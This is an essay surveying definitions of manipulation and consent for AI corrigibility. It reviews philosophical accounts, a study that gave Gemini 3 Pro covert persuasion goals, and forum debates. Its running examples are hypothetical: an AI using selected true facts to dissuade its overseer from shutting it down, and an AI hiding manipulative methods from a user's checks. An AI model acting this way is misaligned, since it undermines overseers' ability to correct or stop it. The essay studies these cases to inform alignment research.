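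Carroll and colleagues also point out that their causal diagrams assume a particular ontology. A diagram needs separate entries for a person's beliefs, her preferences and the AI itself, and an AI's world model may not contain those distinctions. An engineer who searched the AI for an intent to manipulate might find nothing she recognised, even if its plans did influence someone's mind.

### Interference with reasoning

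Another long-standing idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal message to drink Coke would literally do that, if such messages worked. But the overseer's reason isn't bypassed, since she may think very carefully about the facts she has. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a literal reading excludes most everyday manipulation, because people can still think when they are nagged or guilt-tripped.

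A looser reading counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation, which includes too much. Suppose the doctor shows the smoker a photograph of a diseased lung that tells him nothing new. The picture affects his feelings, but showing it isn't obviously manipulative. Wearing a suit to an interview isn't obviously manipulative either, though a suit is poor evidence of how someone behaves at work. We could count suitable emotions as a kind of reason, but then we would have to say which emotions are suitable, which is close to the original question.

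Good reasoning can also be part of the manipulation. Klenk imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but discovers that her voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters reason well from true premises, but Klenk still thinks she has manipulated them. An overseer is in much the same position as the voters if she draws sensible conclusions from facts the AI has selected.

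Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a definition of this kind on 10,101 people. They define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion means giving people relevant facts and sound reasons and letting them think. By that standard the doctor persuades rationally, but it's unclear whether the AI is manipulating, since the facts it gives are relevant and true.

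The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their view again. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment for a trial of a food supplement. The supplements, investment funds and charities were invented.

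About a third of the participants read slanted information cards. The others had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given the covert goal of winning them over to one side. For half of these participants, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

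In the conversations about policy, another language model checked the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It detected at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when the model writing them was instructed to use the tactics, and in 8.8% when that model was given only the goal.

More manipulation didn't reliably bring more success. On policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. The model was most effective on finance. There, the version with manipulative instructions was better than the other at strengthening people's existing views, but not at reversing them. On health, the version with only a goal strengthened people's views less often than the cards did, while the manipulative version was the best at reversing them. Appeals to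 fear and guilt were associated with less belief change and maligning opponents with more, though these are only correlations. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because it counts everyone who changed their mind or behaviour, whether because of a trick or a good argument. The experiments therefore don't show how many people the model manipulated, though they do show how much the answer depends on the definition of manipulation. When the model was given only a goal, more than nine in ten of its replies about policy contained none of the eight tactics. But the goal was covert, so if manipulation means hidden influence, the model attempted it in every one of those conversations.

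Akbulut and colleagues count an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, even if it fails. They contrast this with Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits such techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. If an AI tried and failed to frighten its overseer out of shutting it down, it would have done something wrong by the researchers' standard but might not have broken the law.

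### What the person would conclude on reflection

Byrnes considers a different baseline, the conclusion a person would reach on her own with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By this standard, an AI counsels her if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away from it.

The doctor is giving counsel if the smoker would decide, after enough thought, that he wants to quit. But some smokers might decide that they would rather smoke, and if the same true words made one of them quit, the doctor would have manipulated him. Similarly, whether the AI is manipulating the overseer depends on whether she would want the shutdown on reflection. An AI that is sure it knows what she would want will be just as sure that it isn't manipulating her.

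The definition also ignores methods. By this definition, a doctor who invents a tumour to make the smoker quit is giving counsel, as long as the smoker would choose to quit on reflection. In a more sympathetic case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her away. He may well be right to do it, but another way would have been better, which suggests that he has still manipulated her.

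Byrnes acknowledges that reflection may not have a definite result, that a person with infinite time might go mad, and that not everyone would arrive at true beliefs. He also has no idea what training would give an AI such an abstract aim.

Two proposals in the comments on his post try to avoid relying on a single ideal conclusion. In one, which a commenter attributes to the theory team at the research organisation ARC, the AI consults many possible future versions of the person. Each action open to the AI leads to a different future self, and the AI takes an action only if these selves approve of it on the whole. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paper clips. The self who saw it would approve, but nearly all the others would object, so the AI doesn't show it. It is difficult to decide how much weight each self gets. If a single experience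 would make someone care more about cats, for example, the result depends on how many of the selves we suppose have had it.

The other proposal relies on trust in advance, an idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. People usually expect their opinions to improve as they learn more. But many people don't want to try heroin, even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider that change of mind legitimate.

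This proposal gives the right answer in both test cases. The smoker can expect his opinion to be better informed once he has heard the risks. If the overseer knew how the AI was choosing its facts, she wouldn't trust the opinion she would hold an hour later. But the commenter who proposed it expects the definition of a legitimate change to be as complicated as human values, and the point of corrigibility was to avoid having to specify those first.

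### What the influencer aims at

One possible definition is that an AI manipulates a person when it optimises for what that person ends up wanting. The AI could then give its overseer any relevant information without manipulating her, as long as it had no preference about what she wanted afterwards. Byrnes thinks this definition has a lot of merit, and it clearly covers an AI trying to prevent a shutdown. But it also covers most doctors, who want their patients to quit smoking and choose their words accordingly.

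Byrnes's main objection concerns teaching. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover important truths about the world and explain them to people. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and plans how to correct it. That is optimisation aimed at the student's mind, specifically her beliefs, and because beliefs and desires are entangled, it will also affect what she wants. Byrnes studies AI that would work somewhat like a human brain, and he doesn't think it could explain anything new and unintuitive without caring whether people understood.

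One commenter suggests letting an AI influence people's beliefs only to help them understand a question they have asked about, without considering what they would do as a result. A teacher can similarly want her class to understand an election without caring how they vote. In the shutdown case, we could check whether the AI mentions facts in favour of pressing the button as readily as facts against it. This works less well when a single fact settles the matter, because an AI that explains about the samples in the freezer can easily predict what the overseer will do once she understands.

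Klenk's own definition allows the doctor to want a particular result. It depends instead on how the influencer chooses a method. Honest persuaders choose one because it helps the other person see the reasons for doing something. Klenk calls manipulation negligent influence because manipulators choose whatever works and don't care whether it reveals any reasons, although sometimes it does.

A good doctor would look for another way to explain the risks if the first explanation didn't help the smoker understand them, even if it had frightened him into quitting. The AI would use anything that stopped the overseer from pressing the button. Klenk's definition therefore gives the expected answer in both cases, and also for Byrnes's teacher. It also covers Mark, the politician and Taylor's housemates.

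Klenk's account has some odd consequences. He accepts that a school cafeteria manager manipulates children by displaying healthy food prominently so that they will eat more of it. Two AIs could also say the same words to an overseer while only one of them was manipulating her, because only one would have been equally willing to use a trick. She couldn't tell from a transcript which one it was. Klenk suggests using causal models to test what an influencer would have done if other methods had been available. This may be easier with an AI than with a politician, since engineers can run the same AI many times. Klenk also acknowledges that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work.

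### One core or a family

Since the 1990s, the philosopher Robert Noggle has been looking for a single feature that all manipulation shares. In 1996 he proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Someone's attention falls short if they focus too much on something less relevant, as the overseer may be led to do. But Mark doesn't seem to be giving Carola any false beliefs or unsuitable feelings.

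To cover such cases, Noggle now holds that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, as he explains in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure makes people act against their better judgement. That could well be true of Carola, if she knows she shouldn't give in. It's less convincing for Taylor, who may have sensibly concluded that a cheap room is worth a few beers.

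For corrigibility, the more serious problem is who decides what counts as a mistake, since the AI and the overseer disagree about whether shutting the AI down would be one. Noggle's 1996 version used the influencer's own standards, so an AI that talks about nothing but the freezer isn't manipulating her if it sincerely believes the freezer deserves all her attention. Other philosophers prefer objective standards, but someone still has to apply them. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of overriding a person's reward had a similar problem, because it gave no answer until someone chose which reward to attribute to that person.

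Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation has no common core. She connects the word "manipulation" with a list of features that includes deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but no single feature is necessary or sufficient to make an act manipulative. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, also describes a cluster of features, held together by the image of operating a person like a machine. On his view, acts can be more or less manipulative, with no clear boundary.

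The main definitions give these answers when we ask whether each test case is manipulation:

| Definition | The doctor | The AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values differ from those under the null policy (Harms) | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes, unless it reveals how it chose its facts |
| Incentive and intent alone | Yes, if the clinic pays a bonus | Yes |
| Circumvented or weakened reasoning (Akbulut and colleagues) | No | Unclear |
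| Movement away from ideal reflection | Only if the smoker would rather smoke | Only if she would still want the shutdown |
| Optimisation for what the person ends up wanting | Yes, if the doctor wants him to quit | Yes |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | No | Yes |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | No | Only if she is making a mistake |

Manipulation looks to me like several concepts that usually apply together. The definitions all count Shakespeare's Iago as a manipulator, since he pretends to be Othello's friend and feeds him false suspicions in order to destroy him. But they disagree about guilt trips and nagging, which are standard examples of manipulation in everyday life. If manipulation were one concept with blurred edges, they would disagree only about marginal cases. They disagree because they use different criteria. Some concern where the person ends up, others what she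 notices or how well she reasons, and others what the influencer cares about. The definitions agree about Iago because he meets all of these criteria.

A concept can be natural without an exact definition, as with trees. If secrecy, poor reasoning and selfish aims regularly occur together, a world model that has to predict people can usefully summarise all three in a single variable. Ackerman could therefore be right that the word "manipulation" has no exact definition, and an AI could still learn something close to our concept.

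These features occur together partly because of human limitations. Someone who wants to mislead a colleague usually has to hide the attempt and hope that she doesn't think too carefully. An AI that searches widely for an acceptable way to avoid a shutdown could find one that has some of the features without the others, such as giving its overseer a selection of true facts that stands up to careful thought. This would be a case of what Armstrong calls model splintering, and the AI's concept of manipulation might then be too unclear to determine whether it was manipulating the overseer.

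## Whether a better causal model of people dissolves manipulation

The definitions of manipulation may disagree because the concept depends on a mistake about people. Byrnes argued this in May 2026, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He thinks people ordinarily picture a desire as something that starts inside a person with no earlier cause, and that they judge influence by asking whose desire started the chain of events. An AI with an accurate model of people would know that every desire has earlier causes. If Byrnes is right, the difference between manipulating someone and advising her would fade as the AI's model improved.

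### Desires without earlier causes

Byrnes starts with how people deal with surprise. We often treat our own feelings as properties of things, as when we call a dirty nappy disgusting. Similarly, when an animal or a person keeps surprising us, we treat unpredictability as part of its nature rather than a result of our own ignorance. If we can't predict its movements but can predict where they will lead, we say that it wants that result. Someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict the exact path of his hand, but she expects the cup to reach his mouth. We apply the same picture to our own minds, and imagine a self whose wants are the ultimate origin of its actions.

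On this picture, explaining a choice seems to make it less free. A man who learns that his empty stomach has released ghrelin, a hormone that makes people hungry, may feel slightly controlled by the hormone. A complete mechanical explanation of why he chose his lunch would seem to leave him no freedom at all.

Suppose a thief tells a night porter that a button turns on the lights, when it actually opens the safe. When the porter presses it, we trace the act back past him to what the thief wanted, and no further. We therefore say that the thief manipulated the porter, and we hold the thief responsible for the open safe. On this view, corrigibility means roughly that important events trace back to the overseer's will and not to the AI's.

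In an accurate causal model, a person's will has causes too. The thief's wishes and the porter's both come from their biology, upbringing and debts. Suppose an AI can predict almost perfectly that a smoker will quit if his doctor describes the risks, and that its overseer will leave the shutdown button alone if the AI mentions the laboratory freezer. Both decisions then look like a mechanism's response to an input. Byrnes compares this with coding a user interface or balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody wonders whether the system is deciding for itself.

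Byrnes concludes that manipulation probably has no useful True Name, Wentworth's term for a precise definition that still captures the intended concept when a powerful system optimises against it. Byrnes also doubts that empowerment, helpfulness, responsibility and corrigibility have one.

He doesn't draw this conclusion from the folk picture alone, since everyday ideas about physics are also partly wrong and many of them still correspond roughly to something in real physics. So he looked for a sound replacement for the everyday concept of manipulation, but found none that satisfied him. Demski's Vingean agency, for example, doesn't help, because a woman whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paper clips might pursue them as cleverly as anyone pursues any goal. Game theory can explain blame without uncaused wills, as part of a system of punishments that gives people good incentives. But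 it usually takes people's ultimate goals as given, so it is little help in distinguishing good ways of changing them from bad ones.

In the discussion of his post, Byrnes says he is almost certain that the concept of a sock corresponds to something real, even though he can't define it mathematically, but he wants people to be less sure that the concept of manipulation does. He also describes the idea that desires are uncaused as somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture, though he doubts that the alternatives he knows of would help. For instance, advanced meditators may lose the sense of a self that does the wanting, but he thinks what replaces it is about equally inaccurate.

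### Pereboom's four cases

Philosophers have a related family of arguments about free will, which De Marco and Cyr call manipulation arguments in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. The best-known version, which Derk Pereboom set out in his 2001 book *Living Without Free Will*, is an argument against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and morally responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do.

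Pereboom imagines that Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In every version of the story, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. He acts on a desire that he endorses, for example, and he would have acted differently if he had had certain other reasons. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning changes:

1. Neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment with something like a radio.
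2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and then left him alone.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Nobody set out to make him selfish, but ordinary physical causes determined that he would be.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He argues that the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case.

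Byrnes and Pereboom both doubt that the difference between a manipulator and ordinary causes is as deep as it seems, but Pereboom is asking a different question from Byrnes, namely whether Plum deserves blame. Two causes can excuse a person equally and still differ in other ways. A woman isn't to blame for her death whether a poisoner or a wild mushroom killed her, but a detective has good reason to distinguish the two. Even if Pereboom is right about blame, an AI could have a clear concept of what the neuroscientists did to Plum.

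Michael McKenna replied to Pereboom in 2008 by reversing his argument. McKenna starts with the fourth case, where Plum is like anyone else in a deterministic world, and says it isn't obvious that Plum lacks responsibility there. If no difference between neighbouring cases matters, it isn't obvious that he lacks responsibility in the first case either. McKenna calls this a hard-line reply. It may save compatibilism, but it is little help with corrigibility, because it allows that even a man under radio control may be free and responsible.

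Cyr (2018) explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy* that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account makes free will depend only on a person's psychological structure at the time of acting. Critics object that a manipulator could give someone the required structure. An AI that relied on such an account could rearrange its overseer's desires and then correctly say that she was acting on desires she fully endorsed.

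Philosophers who give a soft-line reply look for a difference between Plum under manipulation and an ordinary person. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible only if the process that produces his action responds to reasons and is also his own. Whether it is his own depends on its history, including how he came to see himself as the source of what he does. A process that neuroscientists secretly implant or operate may respond to reasons well enough but not be his own.

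Alfred Mele also looks at how people came to have their values. He imagines two philosophers, Ann, who works extremely hard, and Beth, who doesn't. Brainwashers secretly give Beth values just like Ann's, and she starts working just as hard. Ann developed her values through her own thinking and choices, but the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her mental life.

Mele, who doesn't commit himself to compatibilism, has another reply that compatibilists can use. Suppose the neuroscientists' equipment has a small chance of failing, so that nothing determines that Plum will kill Ms White. If the equipment works and Plum kills her, he still doesn't seem responsible. So our reaction to the story may depend on the manipulation rather than on determinism.

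Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation changes the kind of causal process that leads to an action. The process runs through another agent in the wrong way, so the manipulated person isn't exercising intentional agency at all. Ordinary deterministic causes don't have this effect. The argument clearly applies to a person controlled by radio, but it is less useful for an AI that only talks, since an overseer who reads a message and thinks it over does seem to be exercising her own agency.

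### Which differences a deterministic model keeps

A deterministic model describes how each event depends on earlier ones. It can therefore also describe what would have happened if something had been different, and this is where honest and manipulative influence come apart. In the freezer example, the overseer waits because the AI truthfully tells her that a shutdown would ruin the samples. An honest AI and a manipulative AI might send exactly the same message, but they would act differently in other circumstances:

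| Change in circumstances | With an honest AI | With a manipulative AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The freezer is empty | It doesn't mention the freezer, and she presses the button | It finds another way to stop her, and she waits |
| She doesn't care about the samples | It mentions them anyway, and she presses the button | It finds something she does care about, and she waits |
| The AI would benefit from the shutdown | It still mentions the samples, and she waits | It says nothing, and she presses the button |

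The overseer's decision depends on the freezer and on what she cares about when the AI is honest, but on what the AI wants when it is manipulative. Nothing in the table requires an uncaused will, and we could fill it in more accurately with a better model of the overseer and the AI. Mele's distinction still holds for the same reason. Whether an influence went through Beth's ability to evaluate her values or bypassed it is a causal question that a neuroscientist could investigate.

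So the first part of Byrnes's argument proves less than it may seem to. An accurate model has no place for an uncaused desire, but it still distinguishes between kinds of causes. His doubt about a True Name is harder to answer. A good doctor who learns that a smoker doesn't fear cancer may talk about the smoker's running times instead, as the manipulative AI would in the second row. The doctor chooses the subject based on the result he wants, but we would probably call this counsel. The model keeps the differences that people use to judge influence, but it doesn't contain a boundary between acceptable influence and manipulation.

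### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter on Byrnes's post objects that wanting doesn't have to involve anything uncaused. In control theory, a system controls for something if it works to reduce the gap between how things are and a target. A driver who keeps correcting the steering is controlling for the middle of the lane. Explaining what led her to do so and how her brain manages it wouldn't show that she wasn't doing it.

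Byrnes replies that an everyday concept can be an incoherent bundle of associations even if a similar, well-defined concept captures many of them. He sees no point in arguing whether the everyday concept was "really" an imperfect version of the well-defined one. He mentions that Dennett defended a compatibilist view of free will in a 1984 book, then wrote in a new preface in 2015 that perhaps he should have told people to abandon the term. The commenter accepts that the ordinary idea of wanting is a mess, but thinks much of it can be rescued with a little work, and that corrigibility remains coherent and useful afterwards.

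Control theory probably preserves the concept of wanting, but it is less clear that it preserves the concept of manipulation. If the AI persuades the driver to move to another town, an engineer can use control theory to describe what the driver was controlling for before and after the conversation, but not to determine whether the AI changed it in an acceptable way.

Another commenter tries to define deception without mentioning free will. In this account, one party tells another something false or only partly true, which predictably gives her false beliefs, and she acts on them in a way that serves the deceiver's preferences. Byrnes replies that an example may not mention free will, but that people absorb its associations over a lifetime of thinking in those terms. He adds that the example relies mostly on two ideas his post had already covered: the deceiver is optimising for what the other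 person will want, and an observer who sympathises with her would see the exchange as bad.

The commenter isn't persuaded, and points out that beliefs and preferences are high-level descriptions of lower-level mechanics, like much else in science. On deception, the commenter has the better case. A detailed model of the porter would show that he falsely believed the button worked the lights. But the definition doesn't cover an AI that frightens its overseer without giving her any false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is also an obstacle to the part about preferences, since behaviour alone doesn't reveal them.

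A third commenter thinks the folk picture is quite accurate because evolution shaped it to track who benefits. On this view, what we call free will is a person's unimpeded pursuit of her own evolutionary fitness. Persuading her to do something is counsel if the act is good for her, manipulation if it is bad for her and good for the persuader, and merely stupid if it is bad for both. A biologist could in principle work out the effects on fitness without assuming uncaused desires. But suppose a couple who hope to have no children pay a clinic for advice about contraception and follow it. The clinic has gained and the couple's evolutionary fitness has fallen, so by this standard the clinic has manipulated them.

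A more modest suggestion in the same discussion is that someone acts freely when the most important explanation of the act ends in her own psychological state rather than in her surroundings or someone else's scheming. This allows her state to have earlier causes, but it also makes freedom depend on which explanation is most important, and that may depend on who is asking. The overseer's manager may want to know why she ignored the shutdown schedule, while an engineer may want to know why the AI mentioned the freezer just then.

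Harms proposes measuring manipulation by comparing a person's values with what they would have been without the AI. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what someone wants. Harms replied by distinguishing ultimate values from the plans that serve them. For example, when he learned on his way home that an accident had closed the road through a town, he took another route. The news changed his plan but not how he judged outcomes. Under his measure, an AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, but would be discouraged from telling intense stories about the suffering of pigs to make that person care more about pigs.

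Byrnes then added a note to his post saying he might have overstated the problem. An accurate model could certainly represent the distinction if a mind keeps its values reasonably separate from its beliefs. But his own methods for giving goals to brain-like AI seem promising to him only for simple, concrete goals, and this distinction is too abstract for them.

### Why parts of a mind must not manipulate one another

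In another comment on Byrnes's post, Wentworth gives a reason to expect that non-manipulation is a natural concept. He thinks general intelligence works by dividing problems into subproblems. A mind might therefore consist of many copies of a general problem-solver, each able to hand part of its task to another.

Suppose one copy has goal A and another has goal B. The first could make faster progress on A by overwriting the second's goal so that both worked on A. If copies did this all the time, the mind would never finish anything complicated. A mind built this way must therefore have some way to keep its parts from hacking or manipulating one another. Wentworth expects strong AI to solve this problem, and guesses more tentatively that there is one natural solution, which humans may already use without understanding it. He admits that the argument doesn't identify the solution.

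Byrnes tests this with the case of a man who wants to look nice tonight but whose wool sweater is wet. The part of his mind trying to dry it considers the hottest setting on the tumble dryer, which would shrink the sweater. Byrnes asks why that part doesn't solve the conflict by deleting the goal of looking nice. Wentworth answers that deleting the goal wouldn't dry the sweater, and that the real danger is that the sweater-drying part takes over attention the rest of the mind needs. He points out that people do get caught up in subgoals and forget what they were for.

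Byrnes doubts that the mind has separate modules in this sense. He compares planning to looking at a large painting. The viewer sees one patch at a time but interprets it in the context of the whole, and he tends to notice inconsistencies. The man thinks about the dryer in the same way, with tonight's plans still in the back of his mind. If he loses track of them and ruins the sweater, he regrets it and learns to do better next time.

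For AI, this suggests that the system should keep the overseer's wishes in the background while it plans and drop ideas that would bother her. Byrnes regards this as the obvious default approach, which he had already considered, and not as a newly discovered True Name. The approach also relies on the overseer's wishes, which the AI may be able to change.

Another commenter argues that Wentworth's point holds even for a mind that works on one thing at a time. A man who needs to buy food may tie a string around his finger as a reminder, but he doesn't consider making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier and buy more. We would like to know what keeps him from treating his future self as a mere tool for buying food.

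One proposed answer is to give each part of a mind a simplified version of its problem. The part that plans a trip to the shop can choose actions such as "turn left at the light", but not "brainwash myself to want only going to the store". This could well work inside a mind, but a part that can't represent anyone's goals can leave them alone without the concept of manipulation. An AI that talks to its overseer can't use this solution, because it can't help her without modeling what she thinks and wants.

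Other commenters suggest that the parts might learn to defend themselves. A part that discovered a trick for overwriting goals might first protect itself and its descendants against it. As the crude tricks stopped working, the parts would increasingly have to influence one another by ordinary argument, with evidence, rival explanations and open disagreement. If so, minds that can repair their own weaknesses may end up relying on something like honest persuasion with each other, but an overseer can't repair her weaknesses as quickly as an AI could find them.

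An AI could also learn what manipulation is from its own case. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell expects powerful AI to develop a notion of its own empowerment, meaning its ability to control its surroundings. Byrnes reads him as suggesting that the AI could then apply its own idea of not being manipulated to people. Byrnes doubts this would work. An AI that wants paper clips has a simple reason to resist manipulation, because it would make fewer of them if it stopped wanting them. People are still finding out what they want, and their objection to manipulation is partly a preference about how they find out, which the AI's simpler concept wouldn't cover.

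Cannell replied that empowering people isn't the same as not manipulating them. He accepts that an AI trying to empower people might decide that manipulating them is the best way to do it, as parents sometimes do with their children.

### The restaurant without an owner

Wentworth and Lorell had developed a related idea in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), which is that an instrumental goal comes with implicit constraints that protect other parts of the plan. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. If a woman's only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake, she doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if she has to fetch cocoa powder first, she will take care not to melt the oven or smash the eggs on her way out, because she still needs them.

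These constraints become broader in a restaurant. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success bakes a cake because a customer has ordered one. He doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools that might be useful for any dish. He also has to put the eggs where the other chefs will look for them, or tell them where the eggs are. He keeps clean plates and counter space available for everyone, while a chef whose terminal goal is the cake might take them all.

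Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an AI needs a terminal goal at all. Agents with very different aims often need the same resources and conditions. An AI that avoided interfering with these common needs would rarely get in anyone's way, whatever they wanted. It would also make its behaviour predictable and easy to inspect. Wentworth and Lorell hope corrigibility would then follow from one coherent idea instead of a list of separate rules.

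In the discussion, Harms objects that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Two agents who know they share an aim will naturally keep each other informed, whether or not their immediate goals are instrumental. He also asks why the restaurant has no owner who directs the chefs. An intelligent agent has good reason not to build limbs that resist it, but this doesn't tell us how to build an AI that keeps behaving like a limb once it is far more powerful than the person supervising it. He expects that an AI without a terminal goal would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, because those are useful for almost anything.

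According to a reply to Harms, Wentworth and Lorell's idea is about the constraints on subgoals, not about agents that collect useful things. The AI could build batteries and robots only if doing so didn't interfere with other plans, and it would have to make them easy for others to use. Harms found this helpful. He distinguishes two ways a planner can protect a larger goal. It can check each action against that goal, which is impossible if there isn't one, or it can limit itself to local, reversible changes that are unlikely to harm any goal.

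Harms still sees a major difference between obeying such constraints and corrigibility, because an AI can obey them without having a principal. He expects fixed constraints to be either so weak that a clever AI gets around them or so strict that it can hardly act. He would prefer an AI with a rough sense of how reversible its actions should be that stops to ask when it might be going too far, which it can do only if there is someone to ask.

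The missing principal matters for manipulation too. The chef's constraints protect what many plans need, which may not include the overseer's existing opinion about a shutdown. If she came to prefer that the AI keep running, she would still have her money, plates and counter space. An AI might find that other plans went more smoothly once everyone agreed. To rule out manipulation, the constraints would have to protect her ability to make up her own mind, and Wentworth and Lorell have yet to show that most plans need it.

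### The moon that follows you home

An AI might acquire the human concept of manipulation, perhaps because it finds it useful to think of desires as uncaused, for the same reasons we do. Byrnes takes some comfort from the fact that people have built science, technology and governments while thinking this way. An AI might also get quite far before the concept caused trouble, perhaps far enough to help people through the most dangerous period of AI development.

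He then considers what people do with intuitions they know to be wrong. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, which means his visual sense of its distance is badly off. He could still work at NASA calculating flights to the moon, because he would use equations and diagrams instead of that intuition. An AI's concept of manipulation could end up like his impression of the moon. The AI would still have the concept and might use it in conversation, but it would plan its dealings with people using a more accurate model that didn't include it.

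One commenter suggests making the AI judge whole courses of events for manipulation, as it does for its other aims. It would then be more likely to notice that many small conversations were together changing what people valued. But the AI might assess manipulation in broad terms while working out how to reach its goals in fine detail. It also can't imagine the entire future at once, so it would have to plan step by step, and the translation from whole futures to single steps might favour one aim over another.

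Another commenter would leave the judgement to the user. She could tell the AI not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. If the AI had a slight fondness for pink ponies, it would have to admit that it had been making futures with ponies sound especially attractive, and she could tell it to stop. A critic replies that an AI with such a preference would look for methods that she wouldn't recognise as manipulation at the time, though she would object to them now. It might also arrange things so that she never asked about manipulation, or so that someone else asked instead. The commenter thinks this misdescribes an AI that really wants to follow her instructions, since it would use all its intelligence to avoid manipulating her.

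Byrnes worries about an AI that wants to avoid manipulating people but also has other goals. People who become good at changing what others want don't usually conclude that they are manipulators. They call it counsel, inspiration, charismatic leadership or, as in the title of *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, influence. The word we choose depends partly on whether we approve. An AI that wanted paper clips, but also wanted to respect social norms and avoid manipulating anyone, could gradually talk people into norms that favoured paper clips while thinking of every conversation as helpful counsel.

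## Consent as a permitted boundary crossing and as a human institution

An AI might talk its overseer into wanting something and sincerely call it advice. Consent seems easier to establish, because she either agreed to delay a shutdown by an hour or she didn't. Consent can also greatly change the nature of an act. A surgeon and a mugger may both cut someone with a knife, but the surgeon's patient agreed to it. Pozen and Levinson (2026) point out that throughout American law, consent separates binding contracts from mere promises, and neighbourly visits from trespass.

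If consent is a natural concept, we should be able to define it without mentioning human customs. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has tried to define something close to it using only probability and causation.

### Boundaries and decision rules

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, starts from living systems, which for him include cells, people and whole countries. He splits the state of the world at each moment into four parts:

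- E, the environment.
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls. A person's eardrums belong here.
- A, the active boundary, which the system itself mainly controls, such as a person's hands and voice.
- V, the interior, which Critch calls the viscera. It includes a person's organs and memories.

With a perfect boundary, the environment would affect the interior only through P, and the interior would affect the environment only through A. Critch calls influence that gets in by any other route infiltration, and measures it as

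Infiltration = Agg over t of I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

"Agg" combines the results for different moments, for instance by averaging them. I is the conditional mutual information, which here means the number of bits of uncertainty about the system's next interior state and next actions that we would lose by learning the state of the environment, if we already knew the system's current interior, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration, the mirror-image quantity, measures the information that leaks out by routes other than action, as would happen if someone could read the overseer's mind.

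Critch then describes the system by a decision rule, which takes the system's interior, actions and perceptions and gives probabilities for its next interior state and actions. The environment is not an input to the rule, so the rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. For Critch, a living system survives as long as some rule of this kind keeps describing it fairly well.

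His example of a harmless crossing involves two paramecia, single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its membrane to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. This is very nearly a definition of consent: a crossing is permitted if it accords with the other system's decision rule.

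Critch conjectures that standard ways of respecting boundaries tend to emerge in colonies of living systems of almost any kind. Parties that want very different things can still agree on whether something crossed a boundary, because information and causation don't depend on anyone's tastes. Respecting boundaries would then be a natural thing for them to agree on when they bargain. He calls this speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it. If he is right, an AI with no human instincts might still arrive at the idea of asking permission.

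He notes that respect for autonomy is a main principle of the Belmont Report, an American code of ethics for research on people, and he compares science to a superhuman intelligence that has to deal with human beings. But people wrote that code for other people, so it is weak evidence about living systems in general. Tapeworms and flu viruses, for example, thrive without their hosts' permission. Respect for boundaries seems most likely to emerge among parties that can hurt or help one another, and an overseer may have little power to hurt an AI much stronger than she is.

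### What infiltration misses

Suppose a surgeon is equally likely to remove a sleeping patient's appendix or leave it in. Nothing in the patient's body or senses reveals the decision, so learning it would remove one bit of uncertainty about her interior, and the measure registers the operation. The measure also registers an operation she signed for, because exactly where the surgeon cuts still depends on the surgeon. Only the decision rule can distinguish the two cases.

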